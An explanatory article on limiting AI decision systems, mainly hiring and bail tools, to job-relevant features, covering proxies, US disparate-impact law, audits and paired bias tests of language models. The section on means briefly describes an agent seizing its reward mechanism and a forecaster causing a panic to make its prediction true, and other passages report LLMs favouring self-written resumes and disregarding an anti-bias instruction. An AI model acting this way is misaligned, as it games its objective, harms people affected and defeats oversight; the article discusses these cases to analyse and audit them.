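# Limiting AI Systems to Task-Relevant Features and Permitted Means

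## What it means to restrict a system to relevant information

A relevance constraint is a rule that a system may use only information, or only means, relevant to its assigned task. Courts follow such a rule when they admit only relevant evidence, and employers and lenders are subject to versions of it. Software now makes or shapes many of the same decisions, and much of it derives its decision rule from records of past cases through training. This makes a relevance constraint harder to state and check than it would be for a program that somebody wrote line by line.

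### How a model comes to use what it uses

Suppose an employer wants software to sort job applications. The developer collects past applications, one per row, with columns such as experience, qualifications and postcode. A last column, the target, records whether the employer hired the person. The model starts as a formula with arbitrary numbers, called weights. The training procedure runs the formula on some rows, compares the output with the target, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. Columns that help predict past hiring end up with more influence over the output than columns that add nothing, but no step involves checking why a column helps.

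The word "feature" can mean either an input variable or a pattern represented inside the model. When a model takes in a dozen columns of data, the developer has at least chosen those columns. But a neural network that takes in raw text or images forms its own intermediate patterns during training, and no one lists them.

How much a network relies on a feature depends on how easily it can extract that feature, as well as on how well the feature predicts the right answer. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) varied both properties in artificial datasets with two hidden features, and found that networks relied too heavily on the easy feature at the expense of the more predictive one. Image classifiers do something similar when they use texture instead of shape, or the background instead of the object. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026)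 reports that when the colour of a handwritten digit correlates with its value, a network learns the colour rapidly at the start of training, and the digit itself becomes dominant only later. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many known failures of deep learning are symptoms of this problem, and that animals and students may be prone to it too.

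In recruitment, a language model can judge resumes by a feature that no employer asked it to use and few would have thought to forbid. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that language models evaluating resumes preferred the ones they had generated themselves to equivalent resumes written by humans. The preference remained when the tests controlled for content quality, and it was stronger in larger models.

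### Four meanings of "relevant"

COMPAS is a commercial tool that helps US judges decide on bail by estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its questionnaire asks about the defendant's usual high school grades. Whether those grades are relevant depends on which of four meanings of "relevant" we use.

A feature may be relevant in the sense that it predicts the outcome, so that knowing it changes the best estimate of the risk, given everything else on file. Restricting a trained model to features that are relevant in this sense does very little, because training already selects for them. The restriction matters mainly when the model is used on new data and a shortcut it learned stops working.

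A stricter reading requires a causal link between the feature and the outcome that someone can explain. *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2018) describes relevance as whether a feature is causally related to the outcome. An example in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how this differs from prediction. Dirty gym clothes are evidence that their owner exercises, but dirtying them in some other way makes nobody fitter. Taken literally, a causal rule would exclude the clothes. It would also exclude most test scores and the step count on a fitness tracker, which doesn't make anyone fit either. A workable rule has to accept a looser standard, a causal explanation that a person can state and others can dispute. For school grades, one such explanation is that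 bad schooling leads to worse jobs, which lead to more crime, but this is about as easy to doubt as it is to propose.

Relevance can also depend on the purpose of the decision. Even a sound causal explanation would not settle whether a bail hearing should count someone's school record against them. US employment law relies on this sense of relevance in its standard that tests be job-related. Purpose is hard to check because two decision-makers can use the same input for different ends. In a well-known admissions case at Berkeley, men were admitted at a higher rate than women because women applied to more competitive departments. Everitt and colleagues imagine two universities that both consider an applicant's choice of department. One does so to fit the right number of students into each department. The other does so to tilt the student body towards one gender, using department as a proxy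 for gender. Both universities use the same inputs, and the causal path from gender to admission is the same.

Finally, "relevant" sometimes means only that no rule forbids the feature. COMPAS collects defendants' high-school grades and their answers about feeling left out of things, and both easily meet this standard. Much of the argument over whether a system "uses irrelevant information" arises because one side applies this standard and the other applies one of the stricter ones.

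### Lists, and checking them

A constraint can be written as a banned list, which names what the system may not use and allows everything else, or as an allowed list, which names what it may use and excludes everything else. A feature nobody thought of gets through a banned list, but an allowed list excludes it until someone makes a case for it. A ban on race, sex and age would not have prevented the resume-reading models from favoring prose they had generated. An allowed list would have done so in principle, but only if its author could specify which features of the text the model may use, since allowing "the text of the resume" allows nearly anything in it.

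Another weakness of banned lists is that deleting a feature can do harm. A research brief in the UCLA Anderson Review considers an algorithm that decides whether a patient needs medical care. If medical records alone produce equal error rates across income groups, leaving out the patient's income group makes the results worse, however one weighs accuracy against fairness. One possible reason is that a thin medical record could mean good health in one group and poor access to doctors in another, and a model without the patient's income group has to treat both the same way.

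Specification is writing the list of what a system may or may not use, and verification is checking that the system keeps to it. Either can fail without the other. Verifying a banned list is quick for a small table of data, because it only requires checking whether the banned columns are present. But a system that passes this check can still behave in the way the ban was meant to prevent.

### The proxy problem in numbers

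A proxy is a permitted feature that carries information about a forbidden one. Suppose an employer had 500 applicants from group A and 500 from group B, and hired 60% of the first group and 30% of the second. The developer deletes the group column and leaves one feature, postcode. There are two postcodes, with 90% of group A's applicants living in one and 90% of group B's in the other. Within each group, the employer hired at the same rate in both postcodes.

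| | From group A | From group B | Hired in the past | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode 1 | 450 | 50 | 270 + 15 = 285 | 57% |
| Postcode 2 | 50 | 450 | 30 + 135 = 165 | 33% |

A model trained on these records without the group column gives everyone in postcode 1 a score of 57% and everyone in postcode 2 a score of 33%. Nine in ten members of group A get the higher score, so the group averages 0.9 × 57 + 0.1 × 33 = 54.6%. Group B averages 0.1 × 57 + 0.9 × 33 = 35.4%. Removing the group column therefore reduces the gap from 30 points to 19.2.

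In general, if the groups are the same size and postcode matches group for a share *p* of the people in each, the surviving gap is the original gap multiplied by (2*p* − 1)². The factor is squared because the mismatch shrinks the gap twice, once when the model learns the postcode averages and once when it applies them to people. At a match of 70% the gap falls to 4.8 points. At 99% it is 28.8 points, so deleting the column removes very little of it. Real application forms contain many partial proxies, and a model that combines them can match group more closely than any single proxy does.

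Averages also understate what happens once the employer acts on the scores. If it hires everyone who scores above 50%, it takes all of postcode 1 and nobody from postcode 2. That means 90% of group A and 10% of group B, a gap of 80 points, far wider than the one in the historical records. (With the group column left in, the same cut-off would have hired all of A and none of B.)

Lenders judged applicants by where they lived long before machine learning. *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains* (Albach, 2021) describes redlining, a now illegal practice in which US banks drew a red line around poorer neighbourhoods with minority residents and turned down applicants who lived there. Some of those applicants had an income or credit history that would have shown they were good risks.

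Screening out the obvious proxies does not help much either. For its real-world datasets, *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) kept only the sensitive attribute and features whose correlation with it was below 0.10. It then varied the weight that a linear model put on the attribute. At a weight of zero, the model scored at or very near the maximum on the paper's measure of fair procedure, but outcomes still differed between the groups. The paper attributes this gap to bias already in the data. Also, limiting each feature's correlation with the attribute does not limit how much several features together can reveal about it.

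Banning postcode as well would close the gap in the example, but only by giving everyone the same score of 45%. The example is artificial because postcode carries information only about group. An actual postcode might also indicate the length of the commute, which an employer could reasonably care about, and deleting the postcode would remove both kinds of information.

### What people think is fair to use

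If the data cannot show which features are relevant, one option is to ask people. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) surveyed 576 Americans about ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire. Of these respondents, 196 were online crowdworkers and 380 came from a panel that roughly matched the census. They rated how fair it was to use each kind of information in a bail decision, and rated each kind on eight properties, including whether it was relevant, reliable, private, a matter of the defendant's choice, or a cause of breaching bail.

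Among the crowdworkers, 95% thought it fair to use the current charges and 94% thought it fair to use the defendant's own criminal history. They were split on personality, 46% to 44%, and 71% thought it unfair to use education and school behaviour. Majorities rejected five of the ten features, although none of the ten records race or gender or is restricted by anti-discrimination law. Perceived relevance had by far the strongest association with fairness. Each extra point on the seven-point relevance scale multiplied the odds of a "fair" verdict by 2.47, compared with 1.29 for the next strongest property, which was whether the feature causes the outcome. The two properties that concern discrimination had no significant effect.

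A single simple formula predicted respondents' verdicts from their ratings of the eight properties about 88% of the time. So people seem to weigh the properties in much the same way but disagree about which features have them. They disagreed most about causes. On a scale from 0 (answers are spread evenly) to 1 (everyone agrees), agreement on most of the causal properties was below 0.5 for all ten features. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues find this hopeful because better data might settle disputes about causes.

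That hope depends on respondents treating relevance as a factual judgment, which Albach's replication gives some reason to doubt. Albach surveyed 2,157 crowdworkers on six kinds of decision (bail, child protection, hospital resources, insurance, loans and unemployment aid) and reproduced the main results for bail. But the relevance rating alone often predicted the fairness verdict as well as all eight properties together, so people may have been treating relevance and fairness as the same question. Albach therefore ran the survey again with "relevant" replaced by "would increase the accuracy". In most of the six areas the new item was still the best single predictor, so many respondents had probably read "relevant" as "predictive". But the full set of ratings now predicted verdicts less well in every area except hospital resources, which suggests that other respondents had read "relevant"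 as "fair". A constraint that relies on the ordinary meaning of "relevant" could therefore be read either way.

People's judgments about which features are fair to use also depend on what they know about the consequences. In *Beyond Distributive Fairness*, 200 crowdworkers per dataset said whether each feature was fair to use, then whether it was fair if it made predictions more accurate, and then whether it was fair if it led to more false alarms for one group than another. Approval rose when a feature improved accuracy and fell sharply when it created disparity. The ranking of features remained stable, with current charges first, juvenile record lower, and age, sex and race at the bottom. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then defined the fairness of a set of features as the share of people who accept every feature in it, and trained a model on each of the 512 subsets of nine COMPAS features.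 The sets that most people accepted gave less accurate predictions, mainly because they approved less of using age, which was highly informative.

Later surveys found much the same order. Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that all political groups ranked the features in nearly the same way, though conservatives rated them as fairer than liberals did. The most conservative and most liberal respondents differed by about one point on a seven-point scale. People who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile records as noticeably less fair. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, asked 234 US participants what a tool for predicting reoffending should take as input: 91.5% accepted criminal history, 35.5% age, 17.5% sex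 and 6.0% race. The causal dispute also appeared in their written comments on age, where some argued that a younger defendant has more years ahead in which to commit crimes, and others that an older one has had time to reform.

The surveys are good evidence about features at either end of the ranking, but not about those in the middle, where most of the disputed features lie. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) also objects that a method which takes its permitted features from popular opinion can bring in hidden discrimination or prejudice. Even a feature that everybody accepts can be a proxy for a trait such as race. The sets of features that respondents approved of in 2018 did produce fairly equal error rates for white and non-white people, but this was because those features happened to have little correlation with race in the two datasets.

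### From information to means

A classifier that sorts applications can go wrong by using the wrong information. An agent, meaning a system that acts in pursuit of a goal, can also use the wrong means. Everitt and colleagues distinguish what a system has an incentive to observe from what it has an incentive to control, and derive both from a causal diagram. Their examples are a hiring classifier that should not use a candidate's ethnicity and a learning agent that should not take control of the mechanism that issues its reward. A channel is a causal route by which an agent's action can affect how well it scores on its goal. For example, a question-answering system that earns a reward whenever its prediction comes true can score through two channels. It can correctly forecast that a company will go bankrupt, or, if investors trust it, it can announce the bankruptcy and start a panic that causes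 it. A list of permitted features would not prevent this, because the system could read only the company's published accounts and still cause the panic with its answer.

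## Employment tests and the rule that they must measure fitness for the job

US employers' hiring tests have had to be relevant to the job since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). The case concerned a North Carolina power plant where, until 1965, Duke Power employed Black workers only in the Labor department. The best-paid job there paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination in employment, took effect on 2 July 1965. That day Duke Power began to require recruits to the better departments to pass tests of general intelligence and mechanical comprehension, in addition to having the high school diploma it already demanded. Labourers who wanted to transfer out also needed a diploma, though from that September they could pass both tests instead.

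Neither requirement mentioned race, but at the 1960 census 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, against 12% of Black men. In another case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used. The company had no study linking either requirement to job performance. A vice-president testified that it had expected them to improve the workforce in general. Employees who had neither a diploma nor a test score continued to do their jobs well and win promotions.

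The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the requirements were still unlawful, because they excluded Black workers at a higher rate and the company had not shown that they related to job performance. Chief Justice Burger wrote that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

*Griggs* created liability for disparate impact, which arises when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group more than others. The ruling therefore requires a test to be relevant to the job only when it has this effect, and an employer may use a test unrelated to the job if it screens out every group at the same rate.

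### From a ruling to a procedure

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines, a selection procedure with an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it by gathering evidence that it measures or predicts job performance.

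The work normally begins with the specification step, a job analysis that identifies what people in the job do and which parts of it matter most. For a job entering invoices into an accounts system, the analysis might show that speed and accuracy matter most. The employer can then validate a test in one of three ways.

*Content validation* shows that the test is a representative sample of the work. Here the employer could test applicants by giving them a stack of invoices to enter. This evidence is direct, but it covers only skills that a test can sample. Under the Guidelines, employers cannot use it to validate tests of traits such as intelligence, personality or judgment.

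*Criterion validation* shows that test scores correlate with some measure of job performance, called the criterion. The test does not have to resemble the job. For example, the employer might test its clerks and compare their scores with their error rates over the next six months.

*Construct validation* applies when a test is supposed to measure an underlying trait, such as attention to detail. The employer must show that the trait matters for the job and that the test measures it. This usually takes several studies, and the Guidelines warn that it is arduous.

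A criterion study produces a validity coefficient, which is the correlation between test scores and performance. It is 0 if there is no linear relationship, 1 if performance rises with scores in an exact straight line, and negative if high scorers tend to do worse. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in performance that the scores account for, so scores with a coefficient of 0.3 account for 9%. Such a test can still be useful. If half of all applicants would do the job well, and scores and performance both follow a bell curve, hiring the top-scoring half raises the share of good hires from 50% to about 60%.

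The Guidelines generally treat a test as related to job performance when the correlation between them is significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong no more than one time in twenty. With 100 employees, the coefficient has to reach about 0.20, but with 10,000, 0.02 is enough, even though it accounts for only 0.04% of the variation in performance. The Guidelines partly address this by calling for close review of a test that combines a large sample, a low coefficient and a large adverse impact.

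### The four-fifths rule

The Guidelines give a rule of thumb for deciding whether a procedure has an adverse impact. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, federal agencies will generally treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact.

If an employer selects 60% of group A and 40% of group B, the ratio is 40/60, or 0.67. That is below 0.8, so the employer would need to validate the procedure. Group B's rate would have to reach 48% to clear the threshold. (The tests in *Griggs*, at 6% against 58%, give a ratio of 0.10.)

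The rule is crude, partly because it ignores the number of applicants. With ten applicants in each group, hiring rates of 60% and 40% mean six hires and four, and one more hire from group B would raise the ratio to 0.83. With 500 in each group, chance alone would almost never produce the same gap. The Guidelines therefore let agencies discount a low ratio based on small numbers, and count a smaller gap that is significant both statistically and in practice. The ratio also depends on counting passes instead of failures. If 98% of group A and 90% of group B pass a test, the ratio is 0.92, which satisfies the rule even though members of group B fail five times as often.

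### Predictors that nobody chose

The Guidelines are written for an employer that studies the job, picks a test for a reason and then checks it. An employer that trains a model can skip the first two steps. Skipping them makes content validation difficult unless the model scores something like a work sample. Construct validation is harder still when the patterns inside the model have no names. That leaves criterion validation, on which a trained model will tend to do well because training finds correlations with the outcome.

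Some of those correlations will be accidents. Suppose an employer has records on 200 employees and 200 variables about each, none of which has anything to do with performance. If it tests each variable at the 5% level, about ten will look predictive by chance (200 × 0.05). Each of the ten will have a positive or negative correlation with performance of roughly 0.14 or more in size. If the employer adds them into a single score, reversing the negative ones, the score will have a validity coefficient of around 0.5, which few real employment tests reach.

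The remedy is cross-validation, which means choosing the variables and weights on one set of people and measuring the coefficient on another. In the example, the coefficient would fall to about zero. The 1978 Guidelines warned employers about "capitalization on chance" and named large samples and cross-validation as safeguards.

Cross-validation does not remove proxies, though. In the earlier example of the two postcodes, the correlation between postcode and past hiring is 0.24, which many test developers would be pleased to report, and it would hold up on fresh records from the same employer. The Guidelines offer some protection, because the criterion should measure work behaviour or performance, and past hiring decisions measure neither. But if the employer switched to supervisors' ratings, and supervisors favoured group A as heavily as the recruiters had, postcode would correlate with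 the ratings just as strongly, and more data from the same supervisors would not expose the problem.

### Whether prediction is enough

The legal scholar Pauline Kim argues that a statistical correlation should not be enough to show that a model is job-related. Models are trained to find correlations, so nearly every competently built model would pass, and the legal test would become a tautology. The employer also cannot learn from a correlation alone why the model works, and so cannot tell when it will stop working. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, makes the related complaint that automated systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain.

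Personnel psychologists reply that prediction has always been legitimate evidence. Long before machine learning, they scored questionnaires about applicants' backgrounds by checking which answers correlated with later success, often without much theory about why. The *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*, from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), advise having good reason to expect a predictor to work before choosing it. But they also allow predictors discovered by luck if researchers replicate the finding in an independent sample.

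This reply deals with accidental correlations, but it does less for a stable correlation that has no agreed explanation. For example, call-centre recruits who apply through a web browser they installed themselves might stay longer in the job, in one sample after another. Installing a browser might show initiative, or it might show only that the applicant owns a computer and did not have to apply from a library. The validity coefficient is the same either way, but the browser would measure the person's fitness for the job only if the first explanation is right. If the second is right and one group owns fewer computers, screening by browser excludes people for a reason unrelated to their work.

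SIOP's own 2023 recommendations on AI-based assessments call for scores that accurately predict job performance or another relevant outcome, and also for content and scoring that are clearly related to the job. The psychologists and their critics therefore agree that prediction alone is not enough, but they have not settled how much of an explanation an employer owes for a predictor that keeps working. Cross-validated prediction of a sound performance measure seems a reasonable minimum, but a model that meets it may still rely on proxies.

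### Federal policy since 2025

The federal government has moved away from demanding such evidence. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The Justice Department went further on 9 June 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) at the request of the EEOC's chair. The opinion concludes that the Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional, and that disparate impact should be used only to detect likely intentional discrimination.

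On this reading, a challenged practice need only be a rational way of serving a valid business purpose. Workplace requirements and selection procedures are "presumptively job-related", and liability is possible only for practices with no plausible connection to the job. This resembles a switch from an allowed list to a banned list. The Guidelines barred a test with an adverse impact until the employer produced evidence for it, whereas the opinion permits the test unless a challenger can show that it is arbitrary or that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

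The opinion mainly argues that because nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, an employer that fears a lawsuit may adjust its results by race, which is itself illegal discrimination. The main example is New Haven's fire department, which faced possible liability if it kept the results of a promotion exam on which white candidates had done better, and discriminated by race when it threw them out. Validation is supposed to give employers a way to keep such a test, but the Office of Legal Counsel considers it too burdensome. It counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a criterion study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study.

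The complaint about cost has some force, especially for small employers, but the proposed replacement would remove most of what *Griggs* established. The opinion's examples of presumptively job-related requirements include aptitude tests and high-school graduation, and Duke Power lost because it imposed both kinds of requirement without evidence that they were related to the job. The opinion tries to reconcile its examples with that result by stressing the serious risk that Duke Power was discriminating on purpose, given its segregated jobs and when it introduced the tests. But the Court ruled against the company even though it accepted that there was no discriminatory intent.

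The EEOC has begun to act on the same view. Its regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 rescinding the interpretive part of the Guidelines, to take effect in January 2027. The agenda also listed a separate proposal to end the recordkeeping requirements (National Law Review, *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda*, 2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the rescission has gone to the White House for review. As of early December 2026, the EEOC does not appear to have published the rule. In October the commission also voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026).

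The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has already deleted the Guidelines from its hiring regulations, but it kept the requirements that federal hiring practices be job-related and based on a sound job analysis.

None of this changes Title VII, into which Congress wrote disparate impact in 1991, and private plaintiffs can still sue. A plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer proves this, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. The Justice Department's opinion does not bind the courts, which will decide how much proof employers need to show that a practice is job related.

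The Guidelines never had the force of a statute. Under Title VII, the EEOC can make binding rules only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting, as it acknowledges in its *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* (2026). But courts long treated the Guidelines' methods as the accepted way to prove business necessity. If the Guidelines were rescinded, employers could still be sued over their tests but would no longer have official instructions for defending them, so the National Law Review advises employers to keep their validation records.

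State law can be stricter. Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in recruitment and other employment decisions, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected classes. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools themselves, and in *Mobley v. Workday* a rejected applicant is suing the company that supplies the screening software.

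## Audits of hiring software

New York City's audit law and the suit against Workday both depend on someone being able to check what hiring software does. An auditor can read the vendor's code, compare how often different groups pass, or submit matched applications and compare the results. Each method can expose discrimination, but none tests whether the software evaluates applicants on criteria that matter for the job.

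### Reading the code at pymetrics

The startup pymetrics sold employers a screening service based on twelve computer games adapted from psychology experiments. In 2020 it paid a team from Northeastern University to audit the service. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reported the results. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though the university team kept control of the methods and findings.

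To build a model for a job, pymetrics had 50 to 100 of the client's high-performing employees play the games. It converted their play into a set of features, 64 in the code the auditors saw. The company then drew a comparison group from its database of past players, chosen to resemble likely applicants, and trained a model to tell the two groups apart. Applicants played the same games, and the model usually marked the bottom half "Not Recommended".

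Before releasing a model, pymetrics ran it on more than 10,000 past players who had stated their sex and race. It required the groups' pass rates to satisfy the four-fifths rule. If a model failed, the company searched for another combination of features, and if none passed, it did not release a model.

The auditors received pymetrics' internal manuals, source code and eight notebooks (documents that combine code with its output). One notebook was a blank template, six came from recent client projects, and the last came with the full data from a finished project. The auditors did not tell pymetrics what tests they planned. They took payment before delivering any findings, and they could publish negative findings after giving the company 30 days to fix the problem.

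The auditors found that pymetrics' code calculated the pass-rate ratios correctly. Training used no demographic data and no overt proxies such as zip codes. The auditors then posed as a dishonest client and manipulated the employee data, but they could not get a biased model past the checks. They also found that a data scientist could skip the checks and upload a model by hand. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors judged reasonable.

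The auditors also examined how pymetrics filled in data for players who had skipped a game, since some groups had more missing data than others. Other methods of filling it in made no real difference to the pass-rate ratios. But this work also showed that men's and women's results differed significantly on 30 of the 64 features, according to one statistical test. With thousands of players, even a small difference can be statistically significant, but a model can add many small differences together. Leaving out zip codes therefore did not rule out proxies. The company guarded against proxies by measuring the gap in pass rates and discarding models that produced too large a gap.

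The auditors agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or look at combinations of race and sex. They also did not investigate whether the games measure human abilities, or whether those abilities affect job performance, because as computer scientists they lacked the expertise. In the federal Guidelines' terms, they checked for adverse impact and left out validation. The company showed them a confidential presentation of its own validation results, and the auditors urged it to publish those results.

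Pymetrics trained its models to distinguish a client's employees from other people who had played its games, not from the client's weaker employees. A feature could therefore gain weight even if it had nothing to do with job performance. If a bank had always recruited from the same few universities, the model might learn how graduates of those universities play games. Testing the model on new data from the same two groups would not reveal this mistake, but following up on the people clients hired could. Pymetrics said it did this, but the auditors did not examine that work.

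### Comparing pass rates under Local Law 144

New York City began enforcing a much more limited audit requirement in July 2023. Local Law 144 applies to employers that use an automated tool to replace or substantially assist discretionary decisions about hiring or promotion. They must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year and must publish a summary of the results.

The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio, which compares groups' selection rates as the four-fifths rule does. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor calculates these ratios for each sex, for each racial and ethnic group, and for combinations of the two. The law does not require any figures on age or disability.

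Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though that figure would be useful evidence for anyone who wanted to sue.

Using the median as the cut-off can also hide a gap among the highest scorers. Suppose two equally large groups have scores that follow bell curves of the same width, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. About 54% of the first group and 46% of the second score above the median, for an impact ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, it interviews about 11.7% of the first group and 8.3% of the second, and the ratio falls to 0.70. The pymetrics auditors avoided this problem by calculating the ratio at a range of cut-offs.

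The law does not require evidence that a tool predicts or measures job performance. A tool that scored applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1 and an excellent audit summary. The closest thing to a relevance requirement is the notice rule, under which employers must tell candidates in advance which job qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. This list is a loose specification, but employers do not have to show that the tool assesses only what is listed or that the listed characteristics matter for the job.

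Enforcement has also been weak. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that employers face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. But in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a critical audit of the city department responsible for enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, and applicants cannot complain about being scored by software if they do not know it happened.

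### Paired tests of language models

In a paired test, an auditor submits two applications that differ in only one attribute and compares the decisions. In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented resumes. Resumes with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

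Language models make it easy to run such tests in huge numbers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models on 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs. They created four pairs of applicants for each advertisement, or 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or White. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

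The table gives the results for race. A positive gap means the model called back more applicants with White names. The last two columns count the pairs in which the model called back only one of the two applicants.

| Model | Callback rate | Gap in points | Only White name called back | Only Black name called back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 953 | 443 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | 871 | 904 |
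| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 | 428 | 467 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 | 1,099 | 1,183 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | 926 | 1,016 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | 786 | 881 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | 381 | 527 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | 193 | 354 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | 404 | 571 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | 985 | 1,234 |
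| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | 543 | 792 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 511 | 895 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, is the only model that favoured White names. Nine of the later models favoured Black names by a statistically significant margin, and the other four showed no significant gap. If we correct for the higher chance of a false positive across fourteen tests, the results for Gemini and Grok are no longer significant, which leaves seven models that significantly favoured Black names.

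The significance test uses only pairs in which the model gave the two applicants different answers, because the other pairs provide no evidence of a preference between the names. GPT-3.5-turbo gave both applicants the same answer in most pairs, leaving 953 + 443 = 1,396 split pairs. If the model had no preference by race, each split would be equally likely to go either way. We would then expect about 698 in each direction, with a standard deviation of about 19. The observed 953 is 255 more than expected.

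McNemar's test turns this comparison into a single number. With *b* splits in one direction and *c* in the other, the statistic is

(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

This figure would exceed 3.84 by chance only one time in twenty, and 10.83 one time in a thousand. The gap is the difference between the two counts divided by the total number of pairs, 510 / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. Because four pairs share each advertisement and are not fully independent, Gao and colleagues also recalculated the gap on 2,000 random resamples of the advertisements, which gave a range of 1.82 to 2.43 percentage points.

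An audit under Local Law 144 would barely show a gap of this size. GPT-3.5-turbo called back about 92% of applicants with White names and 90% of those with Black names, an impact ratio of 0.98. Because it called back most applicants in both groups, the ratio obscures the difference in rejections, which were about a quarter more common for Black names. On race, every model in the table would comfortably pass the four-fifths rule.

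Gao and colleagues also compared male and female names for thirteen of the models, using 48,048 pairs per model. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the others favoured women, by up to 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku, whose impact ratio would be close to the four-fifths threshold. The remaining two showed no significant gap.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training, meant to make models behave better, first overcorrected the old bias and then moved models towards neutrality. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and their before-and-after comparison includes only one "before" model. Release date also cannot be the whole explanation, because two Llama models released four months apart had gaps of 3.01 and 0.16 points. It is safer to conclude that the direction of bias varies from model to model, so an employer cannot infer it from older research on human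 recruiters. Results from one short prompt also may not apply to a working product, since other researchers have found biases that appear only when the prompt includes realistic detail about the employer.

### The limits of a paired test

A gap near zero does not prove that a model ignored the names. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in 2,803 pairs, nearly 12% of the total, but it favored each race almost equally often. It called back so few people that more than two-fifths of the applicants with White names it called back had an otherwise identical counterpart whom it rejected. The model may have reacted to individual names in ways that cancelled out by race, or its answers may have been partly random.

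Gao and colleagues treat the answers as deterministic because they set the models' temperature to zero, so that a model always picks its most likely answer. But the same prompt can still get different answers at this setting. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues used it in a Japanese study, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026). When they removed the names, the two prompts in each pair became identical, but the models still gave different scores in 17% of pairs. This random variation should affect both sides equally, so it does not undermine McNemar's test, but it makes a single pair with different outcomes poor evidence that the name was the reason.

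The Japanese study otherwise agrees with Gao and colleagues' results on gender. Hoffstedde and colleagues converted 60 resumes to the standard Japanese format and submitted each to five models under twelve male and twelve female names. The models scored applicants from 1 to 10 instead of answering yes or no. Resumes with female names scored an average of 0.16 points higher, and the difference was significant for every model except Llama.

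Hoffstedde and colleagues also tried to remove the bias with a prompt that told the models to disregard name and gender and said that "only the content of the work history is relevant to the hiring decision". The gap fell from 0.16 points to 0.14, a change that was not statistically significant. They tried only one wording, and another might work better, but an employer has no grounds for assuming that a model will follow such an instruction.

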